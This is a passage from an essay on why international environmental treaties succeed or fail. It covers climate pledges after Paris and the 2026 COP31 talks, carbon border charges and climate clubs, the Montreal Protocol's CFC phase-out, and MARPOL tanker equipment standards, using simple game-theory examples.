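The same model implies that shallow promises are easy to keep. If countries interact repeatedly and any defection would end cooperation, compliance requires a discount factor of only w/2. At w = 0.02, a government that gave next period's payoff a weight of one hundredth would still comply. A high rate of compliance with Paris pledges would therefore be very weak evidence that countries could sustain deeper cuts.

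Supporters of pledge and review hope that scrutiny will make countries more generous over time. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. Groups of players set a collective target, pledged individual contributions and then decided how much to give. When players also had to review one another, groups set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions barely rose. Governments deal with one another every year and may have more reason than laboratory players to fear a bad review. But criticism had little effect on Canada, even under the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets.

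### What countries have pledged since Paris

By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new targets, according to a draft decision in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiated both Kyoto and Paris, and its name is also used for the UN body that runs the talks. That body analysed 154 plans and found that they would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of roughly 60 per cent from 2019 levels.

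The UN's estimate a year earlier was 10 per cent. The earlier figure included the United States, and the UN had to guess the contents of many plans it had not yet received, so the fall from 10 to 6 does not mean that countries weakened their pledges by that much.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The two figures are close even though the researchers ignore any target that is weaker than a country's existing policies. People in the laboratory pledged more than they contributed, but governments' pledges for the next decade barely exceed their policies, as one would expect if most governments pledge roughly what they already intend to do. Their long-term promises are more ambitious, and warming would be limited to 1.9°C if they kept every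 promise they have announced, including those to reach net zero emissions.

Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate body, judges the record more favourably. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) writes that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. Not all of this large improvement is due to the agreement, because clean energy also became far cheaper over the same period. Stiell reports that more than 90 per cent of new renewable power projects are now cheaper than their fossil fuel equivalents, so a government that builds solar farms to save money will also appear to be honouring a treaty.

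### The American withdrawal

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left during Donald Trump's first term and rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021, promising to cut its emissions by 50 to 52 per cent. It left again on 27 January 2026, according to a summary by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. A month later it gave notice that it was also leaving the underlying 1992 convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country had announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

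No other country has so far followed, although Rosenberg's account of treaties unravelling implies that others should have. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, in *COP31 Outcomes* (2026), counts 193 countries and the European Union still in the Paris Agreement, together producing about 85 per cent of global emissions. Their continued membership is stronger evidence that the agreement will survive than that it is effective, because a country that sets its own target gains little by leaving.

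The American case also fits poorly with free riding. The United States has now joined twice and left twice. Both departures, and the return between them, followed a change of president. The influence of fuel producers and environmentalists on the government changed with those elections, but the cost of cutting emissions and the harm from climate change did not. Aklin and Mildenberger's account of a struggle within countries seems to explain the pattern better.

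The United States accounted for 70 per cent of the rise in global emissions in 2025, largely because electricity demand grew and coal use recovered (AP, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight*, 2026). American policy may change again. In November 2026, after Democratic gains in the congressional elections, American lawmakers at the UN climate talks promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). Other governments presumably now give less weight to any promise that the next American president can cancel.

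### The pact that failed in Antalya

Those talks were the 31st annual UN climate conference (COP31), held in Antalya, Turkey. They closed on 22 November, two days late, without the overall agreement that the Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed. The EU, the UK and several countries that are especially vulnerable to climate change rejected this "Antalya pact" in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, the money that rich countries provide to help poorer ones.

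Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blames the EU for the pact's collapse. In its article *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact without that addition, even though they thought it weak on finance. The British government's explanation is that the text "did not come close to meeting the scale of the challenge".

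Free riding does not explain this failure very well either, because the governments that refused the pact wanted it to be stronger. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a group of determined countries can block a text for being too weak as easily as for being too strong. The pact also probably would not have changed anyone's emissions. A UNFCCC draft of 16 November requested that countries "revisit and strengthen" their targets, and the draft of 19 November urged them to try to exceed their existing targets. A country that ignored either request would have faced no penalty.

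Negotiators did adopt other decisions. Stiell lists a phased start for a mechanism to support workers and communities as countries move away from fossil fuels, a platform to help the poorest countries carry out their adaptation plans, and stronger arrangements for sharing climate technology. But negotiators could not agree on the conference's programme for increasing emissions cuts, or on guidance about what national targets should contain, so both issues return to the agenda next year.

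Some governments made more progress outside the formal talks. About 80 signed up to a global target of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035, and Carbon Brief also describes growing coalitions behind plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Voluntary groups like these can act without everyone's consent, but they cannot put pressure on countries that stay out unless their members are prepared to withhold something those countries want.

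### Trade penalties and climate clubs

Harstad thinks access to markets may be the only substantial reward that governments can offer one another, since sanctions are costly to maintain and large payments to foreign governments are unpopular.

Suppose that each country in the five-country example also gains 1 from trading with each of the others, and that contributors refuse to trade with countries that stay out. If the other four contribute, the fifth gets 5 + 4 = 9 by contributing and 8 by staying out. Full contribution is now an equilibrium, although neither b nor c has changed. But if only three others contribute, a country gets 6 by joining them and 7 by staying out and trading with the remaining outsider, so it joins only if everyone else does. If trade with each partner is worth 2 instead of 1, a country also joins when three others contribute.

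The penalty has turned the dilemma into a coordination game in which all five countries could still stay out and trade with one another. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on coercive trade agreements, players contributed more when trade depended on it, but they still had to expect others to contribute too.

Countries also might not carry out the threat. In the example, each of the four contributors loses 1 by refusing to trade with the fifth country. That loss is worth risking if the threat works, because the fifth country's contribution brings each of them 2. But if the fifth country stays out anyway, they would do better to resume trading.

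*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed a penalty that would be easier to sustain. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can benefit the countries that levy it, because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices, so members would have less reason to abandon the penalty. When Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions, no club formed without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most or all of the regions, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left many outside.

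In the treaty model, each successive tonne of emissions costs more to avoid, so quadrupling the carbon price makes countries cut four times as much at 16 times the total cost. Because the loss from paying the tariff stays the same, a trade penalty can support moderate cuts much more easily than deep ones. Cheaper clean technology would allow the same tariff to support deeper cuts.

Nordhaus's simulations leave out retaliation, a serious omission when the non-members include large economies. A uniform tariff on non-members would also conflict with existing trade rules, so governments would have to change those rules first.

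### The EU's carbon border charge

No country has set up a club like Nordhaus's. The closest thing in operation is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since 1 January 2026, companies that import iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market, and importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

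The charge is small in its first year because European manufacturers receive many of their permits free and importers get an equivalent discount. Under a 2023 EU law, both shrink gradually and disappear in 2034. In 2026 the discount covers 97.5 per cent of a benchmark level of emissions. If permits cost €80, a foreign producer whose emissions match the benchmark would owe €2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A dirtier producer would also pay the full €80 on each tonne above the benchmark.

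The EU designed the charge mainly to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price, the sort of leakage that undermined Kyoto. The charge also gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price. If a government taxes the carbon in steel bound for Europe, the exporter pays no more in total, but the government keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU.

If goods sold to the EU account for 2 per cent of a country's emissions, the EU's carbon charge on imports gives that country's government no reason to price the other 98 per cent. Companies can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which leaves total emissions unchanged. Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports because he thought charges based on the carbon content of goods were complicated and gave countries too little reason to join.

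Several of the EU's trading partners have nevertheless moved towards carbon pricing since it announced the charge. Brazil passed a law creating a carbon market in December 2024. In 2025 China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey adopted a climate law that provides for emissions trading. Turkey sends a large share of its exports to the EU, so the charge probably influenced its decision. The evidence that it influenced China is weaker. The charge covers all three industries that China added, but they are also among the country's largest sources of emissions after power generation, and Chinese officials had planned for years to include them. Chinese permits also cost a small fraction of the price of European ones in 2025, so a Chinese exporter could deduct very little from the charge.

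Many developing countries object that the charge is unfair. Under the 1992 convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that rich countries, which have emitted the most, should do more. The border charge puts the same price on a tonne of carbon from India as on one from Germany, and the EU keeps the money. Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries complained in Antalya about how the pact treats such unilateral trade measures. The dispute had already reached the UN talks a year earlier, at COP30 in Brazil, where governments agreed to a three-year dialogue on trade, according to the American think tank C2ES (2026).

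The objection is right that trade penalties differ from inventions. Cheap clean energy makes contributing more attractive, but a penalty works by making it worse to stay out, and it may leave a poor country worse off whichever it chooses. The EU could offset some of this harm by returning the revenue to the countries whose exporters pay.

Powerful countries can also respond by bargaining over the charge. In August 2025, as part of a trade deal with the United States, the EU promised to work on additional flexibility in how it applied the charge. The United States is the country whose absence from climate treaties matters most, and it is also one of those best able to negotiate its way out of a trade penalty.

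## The ozone treaty and the substitutes for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of an environmental treaty that worked. Every country has joined it, and governments have almost ended the use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chemical companies developed replacements during the same years, so people who think cooperation has to wait for an invention, including Rosenberg, also cite the case.

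### From the first warning to the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use as refrigerants because the alternatives were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and, above all, to propel the spray from aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift slowly up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone there. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1 per cent of the layer would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

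*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how differently Americans and Europeans reacted. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, but its consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most sprays. Other propellants worked about as well, so the change cost little. European governments thought the science was speculative. Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) made CFCs for export, resisted controls for most of the next decade.

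In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. The discovery of this "hole" was the closest thing to a shared shock in the ozone case, and Sunstein thinks it played a large part in the politics that followed. But the United States had been asking for international controls since 1983, and the European Community, which learned of the hole at the same time as the United States, in 1987 still wanted nothing stronger than a freeze. Scientists also hadn't settled that CFCs were to blame until a NASA panel did so in March 1988, six months after governments had agreed on the treaty.

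The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, a compromise between a European proposal for a freeze and an American proposal for a 95 per cent cut. Industrial countries also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit for ten years, and then had another ten years to halve it. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and later brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

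### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA estimated how the protocol would affect Americans and what would happen if the United States made the same cuts alone. Sunstein reproduces the results, with monetary values in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All countries take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
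| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

For the United States, the benefit b was about 65 times the cost c. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefit sixtyfold, acting alone would still have been worth the cost. A country in that position isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't need cheaper technology to make cuts worthwhile. If the cuts had cost ten times as much, the net benefit of acting alone would have fallen only from $1,352 billion to $1,163 billion.

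The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. American cuts alone would have delayed ozone loss without preventing it, because CFC use was growing elsewhere. On the EPA's figures, other countries' cuts were worth another $2,202 billion to Americans.

These numbers are very uncertain. They rest on a forecast of more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives distant deaths a lot of weight. Sunstein also gives a rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1,130 billion in benefits up to 2060 and $235 billion in costs. That worldwide benefit is less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, partly because the EPA counted another century of deaths. If benefits are less than five times costs, a country gains by acting alone only when it receives more than a fifth of the benefit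 from its own cuts. The United States might just have met that condition, but hardly any other country would have.

In a reply to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable, and the gap between the two estimates gives him some support. But Sunstein's explanation depends only on what American officials believed. The Reagan administration was divided until its Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action in 1987 and approved the treaty unanimously the next year.

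Sunstein goes too far in concluding that there was "no incentive to defect". That may have been true of the United States, but he accepts that some countries would have cut less without the treaty and that developing countries had to be paid.

### Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

Rosenberg argues that governments could restrict CFCs only once companies had cheaper alternatives to sell. The opposing view is that the treaty and expected regulation led companies to develop those alternatives.

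DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, even as one of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". It found several candidates, all much more expensive than CFCs, and stopped the work around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation looked likely, and said that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if governments created a demand for them. That year it also endorsed an international freeze.

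Some substitutes for CFCs were already on sale when governments met in Montreal. Aerosol makers had other propellants, and many home air conditioners ran on HCFC-22, a related chemical that does much less harm to ozone. But most refrigerators and car air conditioners depended on CFCs, and no company was yet producing HFC-134a, the eventual replacement, on a commercial scale. ICI and DuPont opened the first large plants in the early 1990s.

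DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs also came after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. On 24 March, nine days after the NASA panel blamed CFCs for the damage to the ozone layer, the company announced that it would phase them out.

These dates count against Rosenberg's version. In 1987 the substitutes for the most important remaining uses were neither available nor cheap. HFC-134a cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced, so it could not have won customers while CFCs stayed legal. DuPont needed governments to take its own cheaper product off the market almost everywhere, and warned that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Its research stopped and restarted with the prospect of regulation, which is probably the best evidence that regulation drove the invention, although it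 covers only one company.

A weaker version of Rosenberg's claim is right, because DuPont already expected to have substitutes before governments agreed to deep cuts. It also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and weren't especially profitable. American producers hoped to do better than foreign rivals in the new market, and European officials suspected them of having developed substitutes in secret. Without the prospect of substitutes, American industry might have fought the treaty as hard as it later fought Kyoto, and nobody can say whether the Senate would still have voted as it did.

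The CFC substitutes also had to achieve much less than the clean energy source Rosenberg hopes for. They had to make cutting CFCs cheap compared with the harm from ozone loss, and governments could then ban CFCs. Costs turned out lower than the EPA had expected, because companies kept finding better replacements. Some electronics firms that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards found they could stop cleaning them altogether.

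Companies paid for most of this research themselves. They had less reason to wait for one another than Rosenberg's argument implies, because patents let inventors charge for their work and the treaty guaranteed them customers.

### The trade ban and the payments to poorer countries

American self-interest does not explain why India or China joined. Both used few CFCs per person and expected to need far more as their people bought refrigerators. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of CFCs. Skin cancer from ozone loss also mainly threatens people with light skin, so b was probably small for India and China and may well have been less than c.

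The treaty dealt with such countries partly by restricting trade. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries outside it. In 1993 they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and stop buying refrigerators and other products from them that contained CFCs.

The ban works like the trade penalty in the earlier five-country example. The table shows the payoffs when trade with each partner is worth 2.

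| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 |

A country that stays out always gets 8, because it gains 2 in benefits and loses 2 in trade with each new member. The tipping point for joining is 2.75, so a country joins once three others have.

Suppose that two of the five countries, like the United States, have so much at stake that they join regardless of what the others do. The other three still won't join, because each would get 5 by joining and 8 by staying out. But if the first two countries pay one of them slightly more than 3, it joins, and the last two then gain by joining even without a payment. A fairly small fund can therefore have a large effect when membership is just short of the tipping point. The last two countries might hold out for a payment too, but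 the real fund avoids that dispute by supporting developing countries generally.

India produced its own CFCs, hoped to export them, and did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In June 1990, governments meeting in London set up a fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

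By then the treaty had more than 70 members, compared with about 30 when it took effect in 1989. If India had stayed out, it would have lost access to most of the export market it wanted and, from 1993, to foreign supplies of CFCs. It now faced the choice in the lower rows of the table. But we cannot tell from the dates whether the ban or the money mattered more, because India joined two years after governments created the fund and about six months before the ban became stricter. India had insisted on payment throughout, and in 1999 the fund agreed to give it $82 million to shut down its CFC production.

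The threat to cut off trade was also unusually believable. Members were giving up CFCs anyway, so they lost little by refusing to buy them from outsiders, and their chemical companies were glad to be rid of the competition. A ban can be expensive for the countries that impose it when few others have joined, as the first row of the table shows. To avoid this, the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The ban on imports began a year later.

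### What the treaty achieved

The protocol now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The concentration of these chemicals above Antarctica has fallen more slowly, because some CFCs last for a century or more. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that it has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, measured relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. Ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates come from the official 2022 assessment and assume that current policies continue. The next full assessment report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US agency NOAA's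 page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex in 2026, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. If levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000, the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

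There is still some cheating, and the treaty has gaps. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported producing almost none. The scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw materials, or feedstocks, and more of these escape than experts had expected. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, describes new research estimating that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

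At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed measurements that show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports can account for. They agreed to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, although $335 million of that was carried over from earlier years.

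The Montreal Protocol also reduced greenhouse gas emissions, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that it reduced emissions four to five times as much as Kyoto, the treaty written to address climate change, was supposed to. Governments did not have to agree on climate policy to achieve this, since the reduction was a by-product of protecting people from skin cancer.

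The substitutes partly undid this gain. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family that includes HFC-134a, do not destroy ozone but warm the climate strongly, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires most countries to cut HFCs by 80 or 85 per cent in stages. The final deadlines range from 2036 for industrial countries to 2047 for some developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 175 ratifications and reports that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. It projects that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The 2022 assessment gave a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

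The Kigali Amendment also bans trade with non-members, but only from 2033. Most countries have joined well before they would lose any trade by staying out, though a government that expects the ban may see little point in waiting. The United States joined in 2022 after a Senate vote of 69 to 27. American chemical companies, which had newer refrigerants to sell, supported joining, much as DuPont had supported limits on CFCs.

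### How carbon dioxide differs

With both ozone loss and climate change, rich countries caused most of the early damage, the gases last a long time, and emissions from developing countries can cancel out what others achieve. Sunstein attributes the different fates of the ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol mainly to what the United States expected to gain from each. Influential estimates at the time suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every country complied. Magraw replied that this comparison plays down the differences between the two problems, and several of those differences do make carbon dioxide much harder to deal with.

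The most obvious difference is scale. The EPA expected the protocol to cost the United States $21 billion over many years, which was about half of 1 per cent of the country's output in 1985. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. The sums needed for poorer countries differ even more. The ozone fund will have about $230 million a year from 2027, whereas rich countries promised in 2024 to raise climate finance to at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and developing countries called that far too little.

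The producers of CFCs and fossil fuels also differ. A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, with DuPont responsible for about a quarter, so governments could control the chemicals at the factory. Coal, oil and gas come from thousands of companies, many of them owned by states that depend on the income. More importantly, DuPont and ICI had the skills to make substitutes for CFCs and could expect to profit from them. A coal company has no special advantage in making solar panels, and a country with large gas reserves can't exchange them for something else to sell.

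Carbon dioxide is also harder to control through trade. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell steel made with coal from steel made without it. The treaty's members faced this problem when they considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. The EU's carbon border charge has to rely on records of how each product was made.

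Even so, Barrett thinks parts of the climate problem could follow the ozone model, with separate treaties for activities such as aluminium manufacture and ocean shipping. The HFC amendment best supports this idea because it covers greenhouse gases that have few producers and can be replaced at modest cost with substitutes the same companies can sell.

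## Tanker standards and technologies that pay once others adopt them

The ozone treaty's trade ban made staying out more costly as more countries joined. A treaty on oil tankers worked similarly by requiring a particular ship design. Governments had tried for more than fifty years to limit the oil that tankers released at sea, with poor results, and in the 1970s they began to require equipment instead. Barrett and Dannenberg report that virtually all tankers now comply, and they suggest that climate treaties could use technology in the same way.

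### From discharge limits to separate tanks

A tanker that has delivered its cargo needs weight to keep it steady on the way back. Crews used to fill some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater and wash out the others, then pump the oily water overboard before they reached port. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo stuck to the tanks, or some 400 tonnes of oil per voyage for an average tanker, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. These discharges released a million tonnes or more of oil a year, about twice as much as accidents did. Countries with oily beaches had little power to stop the practice, while those with large merchant fleets had little interest in doing so.

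A 1954 treaty restricted these discharges, and governments later tightened it. The stricter rules limited a tanker to 60 litres of oil per mile and 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole return voyage. A ship that carried 100,000 tonnes could therefore release less than 7 tonnes instead of 400. The limits would have nearly ended the pollution if captains had obeyed them.

But captains who disobeyed were hard to catch. A patrol had to find the ship while it was discharging, and far from the coast only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could more easily enforce the limit on a voyage's total discharge, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings. Those ports presumably had little to gain, though, from delaying ships that had come to collect their oil.

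In 1973 governments negotiated a broader treaty, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL. By the winter of 1976–77, too few had ratified it for it to take effect. A series of tanker accidents that winter led the United States to demand stricter rules, including double hulls. Most shipping states objected even to cheaper equipment, because discharge limits could in theory give the same protection for less money. Mitchell writes that they accepted the cheaper equipment largely to avoid double hulls. The accidents led to rules that reduced deliberate discharges, a largely separate problem.

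These rules, from a 1978 protocol, covered two kinds of equipment. Separate ballast tanks carry only water, so ballast never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

The *Protocol to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1978) was to take effect a year after at least 15 states, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, had joined. It took effect on 2 October 1983, according to LegaCarta's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*. Owners who ordered ships in the late 1970s had to decide on the equipment before the treaty was in force. But a tanker can work for 20 years or more, so an owner who expected ports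 to eventually require separate tanks had good reason to install them at once.

In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. Tanker owners had strong financial reasons to break both. Both also applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries cannot explain the gap in compliance.

The effect on the sea is less certain. Routine tanker operations released about 700,000 tonnes of oil in 1981 and 160,000 tonnes in 1989, according to estimates for the US National Research Council. Some of that fall was probably because less oil travelled by sea for much of the 1980s. Crews can still dump oily waste from the engine room, and American prosecutors have repeatedly caught them using hidden pipes to do it.

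### Why owners and ports went along

Any port could check whether a tanker had the equipment and detain it if it did not. Owners therefore had to weigh the cost of the equipment against the business they would lose without it. Mitchell gives the cost of separate tanks as $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage. For a ship that makes ten voyages a year for 25 years, this comes to about $215,000 a year, ignoring interest. If the ship would otherwise earn $2 million a year, and loses earnings in proportion to the share of its trade that goes through ports that refuse it, separate tanks pay for themselves once ports handling about 11 per cent of its trade require them.

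The real tipping point was probably higher, because owners could send old ships to ports that still accepted them. But as more ports closed to these ships, their owners would have had to compete for the remaining trade.

Ports faced a similar choice. A country that turns away old tankers when nearly all tankers are old will pay more for its oil, but it loses almost nothing by doing so once most ships meet the standard. It also gets much of the benefit itself, since the ships that visit its ports are among those most likely to pollute its coast. For these reasons, Barrett and Dannenberg call the tanker standard a tipping game, their term for a coordination game with an adoption tipping point.

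Mitchell (1994) explains the success differently. He argues that tanker operators had few reasons of their own to provide a cleaner ocean, and that the rules worked because they took advantage of differences among states and companies to prevent most violations. The two accounts are the same on how a port puts pressure on an owner, but differ on whether governments were waiting for one another or some coerced the rest.

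The American role seems to point to coercion. In the late 1970s the United States took well over 11 per cent of the world's imported oil, so in the example its ports alone could have pushed owners past the tipping point. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States used this power again by requiring double hulls on tankers visiting its ports. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for MARPOL, adopted a similar rule in 1992.

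### Increasing returns to adoption

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes cheaper or more useful to each adopter as others take it up. The cost may fall as manufacturers gain experience and build larger factories. The technology may also have network effects, as with a fuel that is useful only where enough ports sell it. Barrett builds a model of climate treaties around this idea in the slides *Getting to Zero*.

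Suppose that in the five-country example, a clean technology costs the first country 5, and each adopter's cost falls by r for every other country that adopts. Every country still gets a benefit of 2 from each adoption, whether or not it adopts. If m other countries adopt, a country gains 2 − 5 + rm by adopting rather than staying out.

| Other countries that have adopted | Gain from adopting if r = 0.5 | Gain from adopting if r = 1 |
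|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

At r = 0.5 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology becomes 40 per cent cheaper if every country adopts it. At r = 1 it is a coordination game, in which a country gains by adopting if all the others have. The switch happens at r = 0.75, where the cost to the last country to adopt falls to 2, equal to the benefit it gets from its own contribution.

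In this version, c must still fall below b, but with increasing returns adoption itself can lower the cost, so nobody has to invent a cheap technology in advance. A small country still needs the mature technology to be almost as cheap as the old one. Barrett's model also allows the old technology to get worse as people abandon it, as petrol cars would if filling stations closed, and this loosens the requirement.

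Early adopters can pay a great deal. Barrett cites an estimate that Norway's promotion of electric cars cost about €1,370 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, roughly 17 times the €80 permit price in the earlier EU border charge example. A treaty can spare countries this risk by requiring a minimum membership before it takes effect, as the ozone treaty did. In Barrett's model, members switch together once there are enough of them to reach the tipping point, and countries outside the treaty then switch because it benefits them. MARPOL's tonnage rule gave early members a similar, though weaker, assurance.

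However, a mandated technology may not be the cheapest way to reach the goal. By Mitchell's figures, careful handling of the oil could have saved $17,000 per voyage, while separate tanks added $1,500 per voyage on top of $5 million for the equipment. Oil companies liked the voyage limit partly because it would force independent shipowners to recover oil that belonged to the companies. That ownership may explain why captains had so often passed up the saving. The discharge limits were clearly better value in theory, but they were little use if captains ignored them.

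Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the ozone treaty mostly avoided this drawback by leaving companies free to choose the substitutes.

### A vote between two games

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people would accept a less efficient game that was easier to sustain. They recruited 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of five, with 20 groups in each of three versions of the experiment. Players were anonymous, but everyone in a group could see how each numbered member voted and played.

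In the two main versions, each group voted four times, by simple majority, on which game to play for the next five rounds. One option was the prisoner's dilemma from the five-country example, and the other was the tipping game in which players who stay out get nothing from others' contributions. Each player also received 5 tokens per round, so the dilemma paid each player 10 if everyone contributed and 5 if nobody did. Full contribution to the tipping game also paid 10 in one version. In the other, the penalty of 2 for a less efficient technology reduced this to 8.

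| Groups choosing the tipping game | Tipping game pays up to 10 | Tipping game pays up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Second vote | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Fourth vote | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

When the tipping game could match the best outcome of the dilemma, every group had switched to it by the second vote and stayed with it. When the tipping game paid only 8, every group started with the dilemma and ten never switched. In that version, the share of players contributing in the dilemma fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the twentieth. Groups that chose the tipping game reached full contribution by the end of every set of five rounds.

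The groups that stayed in the dilemma had some reason to at the start. Its average payoff is 5 plus 5 times the share of players who contribute, so it exceeds 8 when more than 60 per cent contribute. The payoff averaged slightly more than 8 in the first round but fell to about 5.25 by the last.

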